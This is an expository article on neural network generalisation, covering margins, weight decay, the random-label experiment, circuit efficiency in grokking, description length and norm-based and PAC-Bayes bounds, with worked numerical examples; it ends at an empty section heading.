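# Complexity measures in neural network generalisation and their trade-off with training confidence

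## Confidence on the training data and what a complexity measure is

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to perform well on data it was not trained on. Neural networks often have far more adjustable parameters, or weights, than training examples, and many different settings of the weights fit those examples perfectly, but only some of these settings also work well on new data. Researchers have therefore looked for complexity measures, which are quantities that can be computed without new data and whose low values are associated with good performance on new data. The oldest candidate is the overall size of the weights. Others are the network's tolerance of losing some of its units, the flatness of the training loss around the solution, and the volume of weight settings that give similar results.

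Complexity matters most once a network classifies every training example correctly. Training usually continues past that point, because it can still lower the loss by making the network more confident in its answers. Greater confidence tends to require higher complexity, such as larger weights, so pressure towards low complexity limits how confident the network becomes.

### Logits, softmax and the loss

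A network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and ships produces three raw scores, called logits, for each picture. For one picture, the logits might be 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the network gives cat a probability of 0.844, dog 0.114 and ship 0.042.

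Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.170 if the picture shows a cat and 2.170 if it shows a dog. The margin on an example is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is 2 if the picture shows a cat and −2 if it shows a dog. A positive margin means a correct classification. Training confidence, the probability that the network gives the correct answers on its training data, rises with the margin.

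Multiplying all three logits by the same positive constant c preserves their order, so the network still predicts "cat", but the loss changes a lot.

| c | Logits | Probability of cat | Loss if the picture shows a cat | Loss if it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 2.170 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 0 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 4.021 |
| 5 | 15, 5, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.000 |

To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the correct logit. Writing z_y for the correct class's logit and z_j for the others, the loss becomes

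loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_j))), with the sum running over the wrong classes j.

On a correctly classified example, every difference z_y − z_j is positive. Multiplying the logits by c > 1 enlarges each difference and shrinks each exponential, so the loss falls. With two classes, the only difference is the margin m, and the loss is log(1 + e^−m). *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps this formula for any number of classes by subtracting a smoothed maximum of all the wrong logits instead of the largest one, which makes the margin in the cat example 1.69 instead of 2. With either definition, the loss approaches zero as c grows but never reaches it. A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore always lower its training loss by scaling up its logits, so the loss alone does not limit its confidence.

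A network can also scale up its logits easily, since multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by c multiplies every logit by c. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this direction "naïve loss minimization" and looked for it in small networks learning modular arithmetic. After the networks had fitted their training data, the weight updates aligned closely with this direction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Networks overfit easily on these tasks, which are the standard setting for grokking (a late jump in test performance), and the alignment may be weaker on other tasks.

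Computer arithmetic does impose a limit. Barron and colleagues point out that, when computing the loss, standard software adds e^−m to 1, where m is the margin, and that rounding removes the small term once the margin passes about 16.6 in 32-bit numbers, or about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16. The computed loss is then exactly zero. With a corrected formula, the margins in their experiments kept rising when the weights were unrestrained and levelled off under weight decay (explained below). They add that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so the rounding limit matters mainly for small problems that a network fits completely.

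Extra confidence increases the loss on new examples that the network misclassifies. In the last column of the table, the loss on a dog that the network takes for a cat rises with each increase in c. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the same effect over a training run, in which the model began to overfit in its log-loss and its probabilities became overconfident as training went on. Dividing all the logits by one constant, which is called temperature scaling, brought the loss back down.

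### The generalisation gap and the random-label puzzle

The generalisation gap is the loss or error on new data minus the loss or error on the training data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the error rate, while *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss. Suppose every training picture behaves like the cat above, and on new data nine pictures in ten do so while the tenth is the misread dog. The network gives the same answers whatever c is, so the gap in error is always 10 percentage points, but the gap in loss is 0.2 at c = 1 and 0.4 at c = 2. A quantity that appears to predict the gap in loss may therefore partly reflect confidence. To avoid a related problem, Jiang and colleagues train all their networks to about the same cross-entropy, 0.01,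 because otherwise the training loss could itself predict the gap.

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made it a pressing question why some networks have a small generalisation gap. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with one drawn at random, so the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures. They then trained standard image networks on this data without changing the architecture or the training settings. An Inception-type network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, just as it did on the true ones. Its test accuracy was 9.78% after training on random labels, which is chance level, and 85.75% after training on true labels. Neither result used any of the usual methods for preventing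 overfitting.

Networks also fitted images made of random noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, training accuracy on random labels reached 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any chosen values to n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is roughly 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network.

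Both Inception networks had the same number of parameters and the same training accuracy, but their gaps between training and test accuracy were about 14 and 90 percentage points. A quantity that is the same for both networks cannot explain this difference, so neither parameter count nor training accuracy explains it.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains how the random-label experiment shows that a network's training algorithm can reach functions that memorise, rather than only a small, simple subset of the functions the network can represent. If the algorithm could reach only such a subset, training error would have to stay close to test error, and the network would have failed to fit the random labels, but it fitted them.

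### Measures of a class and measures of one network

Before these results, complexity in learning theory was mostly a property of a whole class of functions, such as all those that one architecture can compute. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. Straight lines in a plane can separate some sets of three points in all eight possible ways, but no set of four in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters is a poor stand-in for the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. For networks with the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number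 of weights times the number of layers.

If a class of functions has finite VC dimension, then given enough examples, training error and true error will probably be close for every function in the class at once, whatever the distribution of the data. The random-label experiment is consistent with this theorem, but it shows that large networks fall outside the range where the theorem gives useful assurance. A class without the guarantee can still do well on the kinds of data that occur in practice. However, the VC dimension is a property of the architecture, so it has the same value for a network that learned from true labels and one that memorised random labels.

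A measure that distinguishes them has to depend on the trained network itself. Jiang and colleagues define a complexity measure as a quantity that relates monotonically to some aspect of generalisation, so that lower complexity should often, though not always, imply a smaller generalisation gap. The measure may depend on the trained model, the optimiser and the training data, but not on a validation set. Otherwise, the error on held-out data could itself count as a complexity measure. The definition is broad enough to include the VC dimension.

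Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, connect the two kinds of measure. Let M assign a number to every function in a large class, and suppose that training returns a function with M = 5. One can then analyse the smaller class of functions with M of at most 5, and if its capacity is low, the result generalises even though the full class is huge. They also list what a good measure has to explain:

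- networks trained on true labels should come out less complex than networks trained on random ones;
- complexity should fall when extra hidden units reduce the test error;
- among networks with zero training error that different training methods produced, lower complexity should go with better generalisation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of how much this achieves. In their view the theorems are still about classes of models, and they know of none that links a single model's simplicity to generalisation as firmly as capacity is linked to it. How simple a model looks also depends on the language chosen to describe it. They conclude that anyone who calls a low-norm solution "simple", and expects it to generalise for that reason, is making a substantive assumption about which models are good. That seems right as a point about proof, but it leaves open whether a quantity can reliably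 track the generalisation gap in practice before anyone can explain why.

Neyshabur and colleagues note that once training error is zero, pushing the cross-entropy towards zero makes the network more confident by sending the logits, and therefore the size of the weights, towards infinity. The raw size of the weights then mostly reflects how long training lasted, and is informative only relative to the margin they produce.

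### Penalty, predictor and implicit bias

Most of the examples in this field involve two standard training techniques. One is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Under plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

At each training step, dropout randomly switches off each unit with a fixed probability. The network therefore trains with different units missing each time, which discourages it from relying on any single one. After training, all the units normally stay on.

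Zhang and colleagues tested how much such techniques explain. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, turning weight decay on changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay on. One exception was an AlexNet-type network, which failed to fit random labels under weight decay. Overall, the penalties helped modestly but were neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

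Such a finding concerns weight decay as a training penalty and does not settle whether the size of the weights predicts which of many finished networks will generalise best. Cheng and colleagues insist on separating these questions, using weight decay as their example. Penalising the squared norm of the weights often improves test performance, but in many networks, rescaling the layers can change the norm greatly without changing the function. The norm is therefore an unreliable guide for comparing networks, even if it is useful as a penalty. Cheng and colleagues generally expect a quantity that predicts generalisation well to be a promising penalty too, but not necessarily the reverse. Even that expectation is hard to test. Jiang and colleagues observe that a penalty can fail because it makes optimisation harder, or because the training algorithm was already keeping the quantity low without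 it.

That last possibility, called implicit bias, is a separate matter. A training algorithm tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even without an explicit penalty. Zhang and colleagues give the simplest case, a linear model with at least as many weights as examples. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights from one example or a few at a time) adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one such sum fits all the labels exactly, and it is the solution with the smallest norm, even though training includes no penalty on large weights.

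A quantity that training keeps low does not necessarily predict generalisation. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm solutions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On raw pixels, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. This is a hard test of the norm because the two solutions use different input features, but a measure meant to rank networks of different designs has to work in comparisons at least as hard.

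## How a complexity penalty is balanced against confidence

Weight decay is the simplest way to limit a network's confidence. It adds a penalty for large weights to the cross-entropy, and the total is lowest where a slight increase in the weights would raise the penalty by as much as it lowered the cross-entropy.

### The penalised objective and its solution

Let P be the parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights. With a penalty of strength α, training minimises

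objective = cross-entropy + (α/2) P².

The result depends on how quickly the margin m grows with P. In a network with κ layers, ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^κ, because each layer contributes one factor of c. Networks whose outputs scale by a fixed power in this way are called homogeneous. Scaling one solution up or down then gives

m = k P^κ,

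where k is the solution's efficiency, meaning the margin it produces at a norm of 1. Two solutions can classify every training example correctly and still have very different values of k.

Suppose there are two classes, all training examples have the same margin, and κ = 2, so that m = kP². The objective is log(1 + e^(−kP²)) + (α/2)P². Let p be the training confidence. A small increase in P² lowers the cross-entropy at the rate k(1 − p) and raises the penalty at the rate α/2. Setting the two rates equal gives

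p = 1 − α/(2k).

This holds when k is greater than α. A less efficient solution shrinks to zero weights, and the network then gives each class a probability of one half. With α = 0.02, two solutions of different efficiency give the following results.

| Efficiency k | Confidence | Margin | Squared norm | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
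| 0.25 | 96% | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.041 | 0.127 | 0.168 |

Both solutions fit the data, but the inefficient one has three times the total loss because its weights are larger and it is still less confident. Raising its confidence to 99% would require a squared weight norm of 18.4 and increase its total loss to 0.194.

The efficient solution has the lower total for any α and any κ, because it can match the inefficient solution's margin, and therefore its cross-entropy, with a smaller norm. For κ = 2, the lowest total is −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε), where ε = α/(2k). This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. It depends only on the ratio of α to k, so making a solution four times as efficient lowers its total exactly as much as dividing α by four.

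The formula for p also holds with more than two classes if the wrong classes have equal logits, but the margin has to be larger for the same confidence. With 113 classes, 99% confidence requires a margin of 9.3 instead of 4.6.

Depth makes a bigger difference. If κ is above 2, the margin grows too slowly to offset the penalty when the norm is near zero. Zero weights are then always a local minimum of the objective, so a deep network has to start with weights large enough to avoid converging to it.

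### Two circuits in one network

A network can also contain several solutions at once. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) models a network as a set of circuits, which are internal mechanisms that map inputs to logits. In this model, each circuit has its own weights, and the network adds up the circuits' logits. The paper uses the model to explain grokking as a shift from a circuit that memorises to one that generalises.

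Take two circuits with efficiencies k₁ and k₂. The margins add, so m = m₁ + m₂, and because the weights are separate, the squared norms add too. For a given total margin the cross-entropy is fixed, and the best division is the one with the smallest total squared norm. A circuit that supplies a margin of mᵢ needs a squared norm of

Pᵢ² = (mᵢ/kᵢ)^(2/κ).

If κ is above 2, the exponent 2/κ is below 1, so each extra unit of margin from a circuit adds less to the penalty than the one before. Splitting the margin between circuits loses this advantage, so the penalty is lowest when the whole margin comes from the more efficient circuit.

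If κ is below 2, each extra unit of margin from a circuit adds more penalty than the one before, and the first small amount from an unused circuit adds almost none. Both circuits therefore contribute, up to the point where one more unit of margin would add the same penalty from either. At that point, the norms are proportional to k^(1/(2 − κ)). For κ = 1, the norms are proportional to the efficiencies, and the margins are proportional to the squares of the efficiencies.

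At κ = 2 the penalty is linear, m₁/k₁ + m₂/k₂. The more efficient circuit therefore supplies all of m₁ + m₂, unless the two circuits are equally efficient, in which case every division between them gives the same penalty.

The next table gives the squared norm needed for a total margin of 4 from circuits with efficiencies 1 and 0.5. The middle column uses the division that is best for κ = 1.

| κ | All from the efficient circuit | 3.2 from the efficient, 0.8 from the other | All from the inefficient circuit |
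|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 12.8 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Varma and colleagues prove the result for any number of circuits, assuming they all produce identical logits on the training data. They also prove it for other penalties. If the penalty sums the weights' absolute values raised to the power q, the threshold becomes κ = q. With q = 1, even a linear model uses only its most efficient circuit, which fits the tendency of absolute-value penalties in linear regression to set many coefficients to zero.

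They also trained a version of the model by gradient descent. Each circuit was a fixed lookup table that was correct on every training example, and training changed only the weight on each table. On test examples, the generalising table was correct and the memorising table was confidently wrong. The memorising table needed twice the norm to produce the same logits, and κ was 1.2. By their theorem, minimising the total loss gives the generalising circuit eight times the weight of the memorising circuit, so some memorisation remains at the optimum.

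Varma and colleagues made the generalising circuit slow to learn by making each circuit's weight a product of two factors and starting one of the generalising circuit's factors close to zero. The test loss then fell long after the training loss, as it does in grokking. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the other circuit, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss. In this model, efficiency determines which circuit eventually dominates, and the difference in learning speed produces the delay.

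The theory does not predict whether a real network ends up with one circuit or a mixture, since that depends on the network's effective κ. In the paper's experiments on small transformers, a few runs settled at intermediate test accuracy, as a mixture would. The training objective does not include performance on new data, so weight decay favours an efficient circuit whether or not it generalises. The theory must therefore also explain why generalising circuits would be the efficient ones.

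### Scaling a circuit up or copying it

Vikrant Varma, the paper's first author, said in an interview with Daniel Filan that under a penalty on squared weights, duplicating a circuit is more efficient than scaling up all its weights, if the network has room for the copy.

The formula for the margin provides a check. Suppose N copies of a circuit share a fixed total norm P. The squared norms add up to P², so each copy has a norm of P/√N and produces a margin of k(P/√N)^κ. Together they produce

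N × k(P/√N)^κ = N^(1 − κ/2) × kP^κ.

For κ = 1, four copies produce twice the margin of a single circuit with the same total norm. For κ = 2 they produce the same margin, and for κ = 3 half as much. Varma's remark therefore holds for κ below 2 but not above it, at least for complete copies with separate weights. The threshold is the same as before because copies are circuits of equal efficiency. Later in the interview, Varma explains the threshold by whether the logits grow faster than the square of the norm, and Filan compares the two cases to investments with increasing or diminishing returns.

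Copying part of a circuit can have a different effect from copying all of it. The contribution of a single ReLU unit in a deep network grows with the square of its incoming and outgoing weights when they are scaled together, so κ is 2 for this part alone. Replacing the unit with four copies, each with its weights halved, leaves both the function and the total norm unchanged. A deep network can therefore spread a computation over many units without increasing the norm, even though copying the whole circuit would be wasteful.

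### Where real networks depart from the model

Varma calls the model's assumption of independent circuits "completely unrealistic", but says the model still makes good predictions. He says that the parameter norm in trained networks comes largely from the same weights before and after the switch from memorising to generalising, with far more overlap than chance would produce. He suspects that both circuits use whichever weights happened to be large at the start.

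When two circuits use different weights, their squared norms add, so circuits with norms of 3 and 4 have a combined squared norm of 25. If they use the same weights, adding the two sets of values can give a squared norm anywhere from 1 to 49, depending on how far they reinforce or cancel each other. The derivation of the threshold at κ = 2 assumes that the squared norms add, so it no longer applies when the circuits overlap.

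The margins may not add either. In the model, the circuits' outputs combine only at the logits, but in a real network later layers can process them together. Filan points out that a network is nonlinear in its weights, so adding two weight settings does not generally add their outputs.

Varma expects a memorising circuit to become a different memorising circuit as it grows, with its norm distributed differently, rather than only change in scale. A circuit's margin also varies between examples. If it did not, test accuracy would jump from 0% to 100% as soon as the generalising logit overtook the memorising one. Real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalising circuit is more confident on some examples than on others.

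The power law m = kP^κ is an idealisation, since biases and attention layers break the exact scaling. Varma and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks the weights in a separate operation, so training need not converge to the minimum of cross-entropy plus (α/2)P².

These departures affect the exact threshold and proportions more than the basic comparison. If one solution reaches every margin with a smaller norm than another, its total loss is lower, whatever their internal structure. The comparison would also work with a different measure of complexity in place of P², such as robustness to dropout, which Varma suggests.

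### The penalty as a prior and as a description length

Two older readings of the penalty explain why squared weights might count as complexity at all. One comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we expect each weight to come independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weight setting after seeing n examples is proportional to the probability it gives the observed labels times exp(−P²/(2σ²)). Taking minus the logarithm and dividing by n gives, up to a constant,

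average cross-entropy + P²/(2nσ²).

This is the penalised objective with α = 1/(nσ²), so its minimiser is the most probable weight setting. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.02 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.22 for each weight. On this reading, high confidence is improbable in advance because it takes large weights, and an efficient solution reaches it with weights that are likely under the prior. This reading also implies that α should shrink as the dataset grows, because keeping α fixed while doubling the dataset is equivalent to halving the prior variance.

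The other reading treats training as compression. Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) that networks generalise well when their weights contain much less information than the training outputs. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit a network and then the corrections its predictions need. If both the errors and the weights are coded using Gaussian distributions, the message length is a squared error plus a penalty on squared weights.

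For a classifier, cross-entropy measures the number of bits needed for the corrections. A correct label takes 0.015 bits if the network gave it a probability of 99%, and 0.059 bits at 96%. Greater confidence in the correct labels therefore reduces the bits needed to send them, while larger weights increase the bits needed to describe the network. Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and no code can shorten them on average, so a network that reproduces them all has to hold at least that much information in its weights. True labels depend on the content of the pictures, so a much shorter description may be enough.

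Hinton and van Camp go beyond ordinary weight decay by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusting the noise level during training. A weight that tolerates noise needs less precision. If a weight has mean μ and noise of standard deviation s, and the prior has standard deviation σ, its information content in natural units is

log(σ/s) + (s² + μ²)/(2σ²) − 1/2.

With σ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.8 bits for s = 0.1 and 0.6 bits for s = 0.5, so the same average weight adds a much smaller penalty when the network doesn't need its exact value. Ordinary weight decay captures only the μ² term, which is the only term that varies if every weight has the same fixed noise. The noise terms link the parameter norm to flatness, since the weights of a flat solution can change without increasing the loss much.

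Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, connect the two readings. In bits-back coding, which they trace to Wallace in 1990 and then to Hinton and van Camp, the sender picks each weight at random from its noisy distribution. The receiver can recover the random bits used for the choice, so those bits do not count towards the message length. This length is also the cost function of a Bayesian method that approximates the full distribution over weights. Both readings still depend on the choice of Gaussian, because different networks would count as simple under a different prior or code.

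### What remains as the penalty vanishes

Weakening the penalty lets confidence rise, but efficiency still matters. For κ = 2, the two solutions compared earlier change as follows.

| α | Confidence, k = 1 | Squared norm, k = 1 | Total, k = 1 | Total, k = 0.25 | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 4.6 | 0.0560 | 0.1679 | 3.0 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0079 | 0.0261 | 3.3 |
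| 0.0002 | 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.0010 | 0.0035 | 3.5 |

As α shrinks, both totals approach zero, but their ratio rises slowly towards 4, the ratio of the efficiencies. Each tenfold cut in α adds about 2.3 to both the efficient solution's margin and its squared norm, P², so the margin grows without bound while its ratio to P² stays at 1.

Dividing the margin by P^κ gives the normalised margin, which does not change when all the weights are scaled together. In this simple model it equals the efficiency k. On real data, margins differ between examples, so the normalised margin is usually the smallest margin in the training set divided by P^κ.

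Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved the general result for linear models in 2003. If some linear model classifies all the training data correctly, then as the penalty goes to zero, the minimiser's normalised margin approaches the largest possible value. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, extended this to homogeneous networks of any depth and width, for two classes or more. They summarise the reason in an approximate formula, which in the notation used here reads

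objective ≈ exp(−γP^κ) + (α/2)P²,

where γ is the normalised margin. For a given norm, a larger γ always makes the objective smaller.

As the penalty weight α shrinks to zero, the lowest possible objective also goes to zero. Cross-entropy is positive at every finite margin, so the optimal solution's margins must grow without limit, and its norm must grow with them. Confidence on every training example then approaches 100%. The normalised margin stays bounded because the data and the architecture set its maximum.

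Because the loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, the example with the smallest margin contributes nearly all of the loss when all the margins are large. Rosset and colleagues show that this also happens with other losses, provided that cutting a margin by a fixed percentage multiplies the loss by an ever larger factor as the margin grows. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines both meet this condition. A loss such as 1/m, where m is the margin, does not, because cutting any margin by 10% raises the loss by the same 11%.

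In practice, α may have to be extremely small before the limit applies. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and two solutions with κ = 2. The first has a normalised margin of 1 on every example, while the second has 0.9 on one example and far larger margins on the rest. The penalised objective is lower for the first solution only once α falls to about 10⁻⁴⁷, when that solution's unnormalised margins are around 108. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss to zero long before that. If the single low margin is 0.5 instead of 0.9, an α somewhat below 10⁻⁹ is enough. This example is close to a worst case, but at ordinary penalty strengths the minimiser may well have a slightly smaller minimum margin in exchange for larger margins elsewhere. Wei and colleagues also prove that an approximate minimiser can come close to the largest margin.

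Their theorem describes the global minimum, which training may not find. For two-layer networks of infinite width, they prove that a noisy form of gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to this minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their guarantee does not cover networks of finite width.

Wei and colleagues also tested a small penalty on a two-layer network, using 200 artificial examples labelled by a smaller network. Training error reached zero within the first 50 of 20,000 steps. Over 20 trials, the networks with a penalty ended with a larger normalised margin and higher test accuracy than those without one. However, the starting weights were large, which tends to keep an unpenalised network close to its random initial features, so the benefit may be smaller with more typical starting weights.

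A large margin does not guarantee good predictions. Rosset and colleagues ask whether models at the limit predict well or whether a definite penalty always does better, and they write that statistical intuition favours the penalty. They cite earlier experiments in which maximising the margin did not help, but also many cases in which it gave reasonable models without overfitting.

When α = 0, the objective has no minimiser, because scaling up any solution that fits the data keeps lowering its loss, regardless of its efficiency. A preference for large normalised margins would then have to come from the training algorithm.

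## Parameter norm and the generalisation bounds built on it

An efficient solution reaches its margins with small weights. Small weights limit how fast the logits can change with the input, so nearby inputs must get similar logits. This is one reason to expect an efficient solution to do well on new data.

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so when the input moves, the logits move at most S₁ × S₂ × … × S_κ times as far, where Sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, its greatest rate of change. A layer's spectral norm never exceeds the square root of its sum of squared weights, so the product is at most (P/√κ)^κ.

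In the earlier weight-decay example with κ = 2, the efficient solution had a squared norm of 4.6 and a margin of 4.6. Its logits can therefore change at most 2.3 times as fast as its input. The difference between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast as that, so an input must move at least 1.41 before the predicted class changes. The inefficient solution had a squared norm of 12.7 and a margin of 3.2, which guarantees that the class stays the same only within a distance of 0.35.

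However, smoothness alone gives a weak guarantee about new data, so useful bounds need more information about the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that an argument using only the Lipschitz constant requires a number of training examples that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, doubling the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the margin multiplies the number of examples required by 2 to the power 2,352.

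### Norm relative to margin

The norm alone gives no information about classification error. In a homogeneous network with five layers, dividing every weight by 10 divides the norm by 10 and the logits by 100,000 but leaves every predicted class the same. Repeating the division makes the norm arbitrarily small without changing the error rate. A bound on the error rate therefore has to compare the norm with a quantity that shrinks with it, such as the margin.

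The smallest margin in the training set is fragile because a single odd example can determine it. Neyshabur and colleagues instead use the margin that 5% of training examples fall below. They report that using other cutoffs between 0.1% and 10% hardly affected their comparisons.

### Two bounds from layer norms

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the error on new data, except with a small probability δ that the training set is unrepresentative. Margin bounds have roughly this form:

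error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin below t + complexity/(t√n) + a small term that depends on δ.

Here n is the number of training examples and t is an adjustable threshold. Raising t shrinks the complexity term but makes more training examples count as failures. If a network has large margins on nearly all its training examples, few of them count as failures even when t is large.

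In a bound that Neyshabur proved with co-workers in 2015, the complexity is proportional to

2F₁ × 2F₂ × … × 2F_κ,

where Fᵢ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer i. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies both this product and the margins by c^κ, so their ratio does not change. The number of hidden units does not appear in the formula. The factors of 2 make the bound grow exponentially with depth, and so do the layer norms whenever they exceed 1. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, the factors of 2 may be avoidable, but some exponential dependence on depth is not, unless one assumes more about the weights.

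Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replace most of this product with spectral norms. Their spectral complexity is

R = (S₁ × … × S_κ) × (Σ (dᵢ/Sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2), with the sum running over the layers.

The first factor limits how fast the logits can change. The second corrects for how much each layer's weights differ from a reference matrix fixed in advance. For each unit in layer i, the difference between its incoming weights and the reference weights is a vector, and dᵢ is the sum of these vectors' lengths. The complexity term is of order B × R × log(W)/(t√n), where B is the typical length of an input and W is the width of the widest layer.

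Suppose a network has five layers and each weight matrix is the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1, but its squared weights sum to 1,024, so Fᵢ is 32. The 2015 product is then about 1.07 billion. R × log(W) is about 79,000 if the reference is zero, but 0 if the reference is the identity matrix, because the weights then equal the reference. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, and zero for older designs such as AlexNet.

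### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory gives guarantees for a network whose weights include random noise. Neyshabur and colleagues use Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight and a Gaussian prior with the same σ, centred on zero. Their bound is then

average error of the noisy network on new data ≤ training error + expected sharpness + 4√((P²/(2σ²) + log(2n/δ))/n).

The training error is measured without noise, and the expected sharpness is the average amount by which noise raises it. The term P²/(2σ²) is the information content of the weights, given by the description-length formula when the noise has the same spread as the prior. Increasing σ shrinks this term but usually increases the expected sharpness, so the best σ balances the two and is larger for a flat solution than for a sharp one.

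The Inception network that fitted random labels had about 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training examples. If σ equals the typical size of a weight, P²/(2σ²) is half the number of weights, whatever the norm. With δ = 0.01, the last term of the bound is then about 16, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only if the noise is at least 16 times as large as a typical weight, and few networks would still classify anything correctly with that much noise. In this simple form, the bound therefore guarantees nothing about such a network's error, even though it is sensitive to both norm and flatness.

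Neyshabur and colleagues mention two refinements, scaling each weight's noise to its size and optimising the noise numerically, but they preferred to plot expected sharpness against the norm term for a range of noise levels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, networks trained on random labels had a higher norm than those trained on true labels. Sharpness alone was less reliable, because in their smaller networks it was lower after training on random labels than on true ones.

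### Normalised margins on true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones, without weight decay or other regularisation. The raw margins of the two trained networks had similar distributions, so the network that had memorised its labels could not be distinguished by its confidence on the training data. After they divided every margin by the spectral complexity and a factor for the size of the inputs, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones. Memorising was therefore less efficient in the previous section's sense, with spectral complexity replacing a power of the parameter norm.

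Other datasets mostly fell in the expected order. MNIST, on which many methods reach about 1% test error, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. When both datasets had random labels, MNIST's margins dropped slightly below CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-100 divides photographs similar to CIFAR-10's into 100 classes, and its margins with true labels were about as small as those of CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network had high test error on CIFAR-100 but still learned something real about the classes, so small normalised margins do not necessarily mean pure memorisation.

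During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth, so the extra confidence from longer training no longer counted as extra complexity. Weight decay, however, did not visibly improve the normalised margins. Wei and colleagues did find larger normalised margins with a small penalty, but they used a two-layer network with large starting weights and divided by the parameter norm.

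Neyshabur and colleagues found a similar difference between true and random labels with four norm-based measures, including the product of layer norms. The difference widened as they added training examples, as one would expect if each random label takes extra capacity to store. In another experiment, they trained networks to fit 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images together with varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks had zero error on the 10,000 images, but those that fit more random labels had higher test errors and higher norms relative to their margins.

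The measures failed to explain the effect of width, which Neyshabur and colleagues had listed among the things a good complexity measure has to explain. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and adding more continued to reduce the test error. The norm-based measures fell as width increased to 128 units, but beyond that the product of layer norms rose. The PAC-Bayes measure also failed to explain the improvement beyond 128 units.

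### Bounds above 100% error

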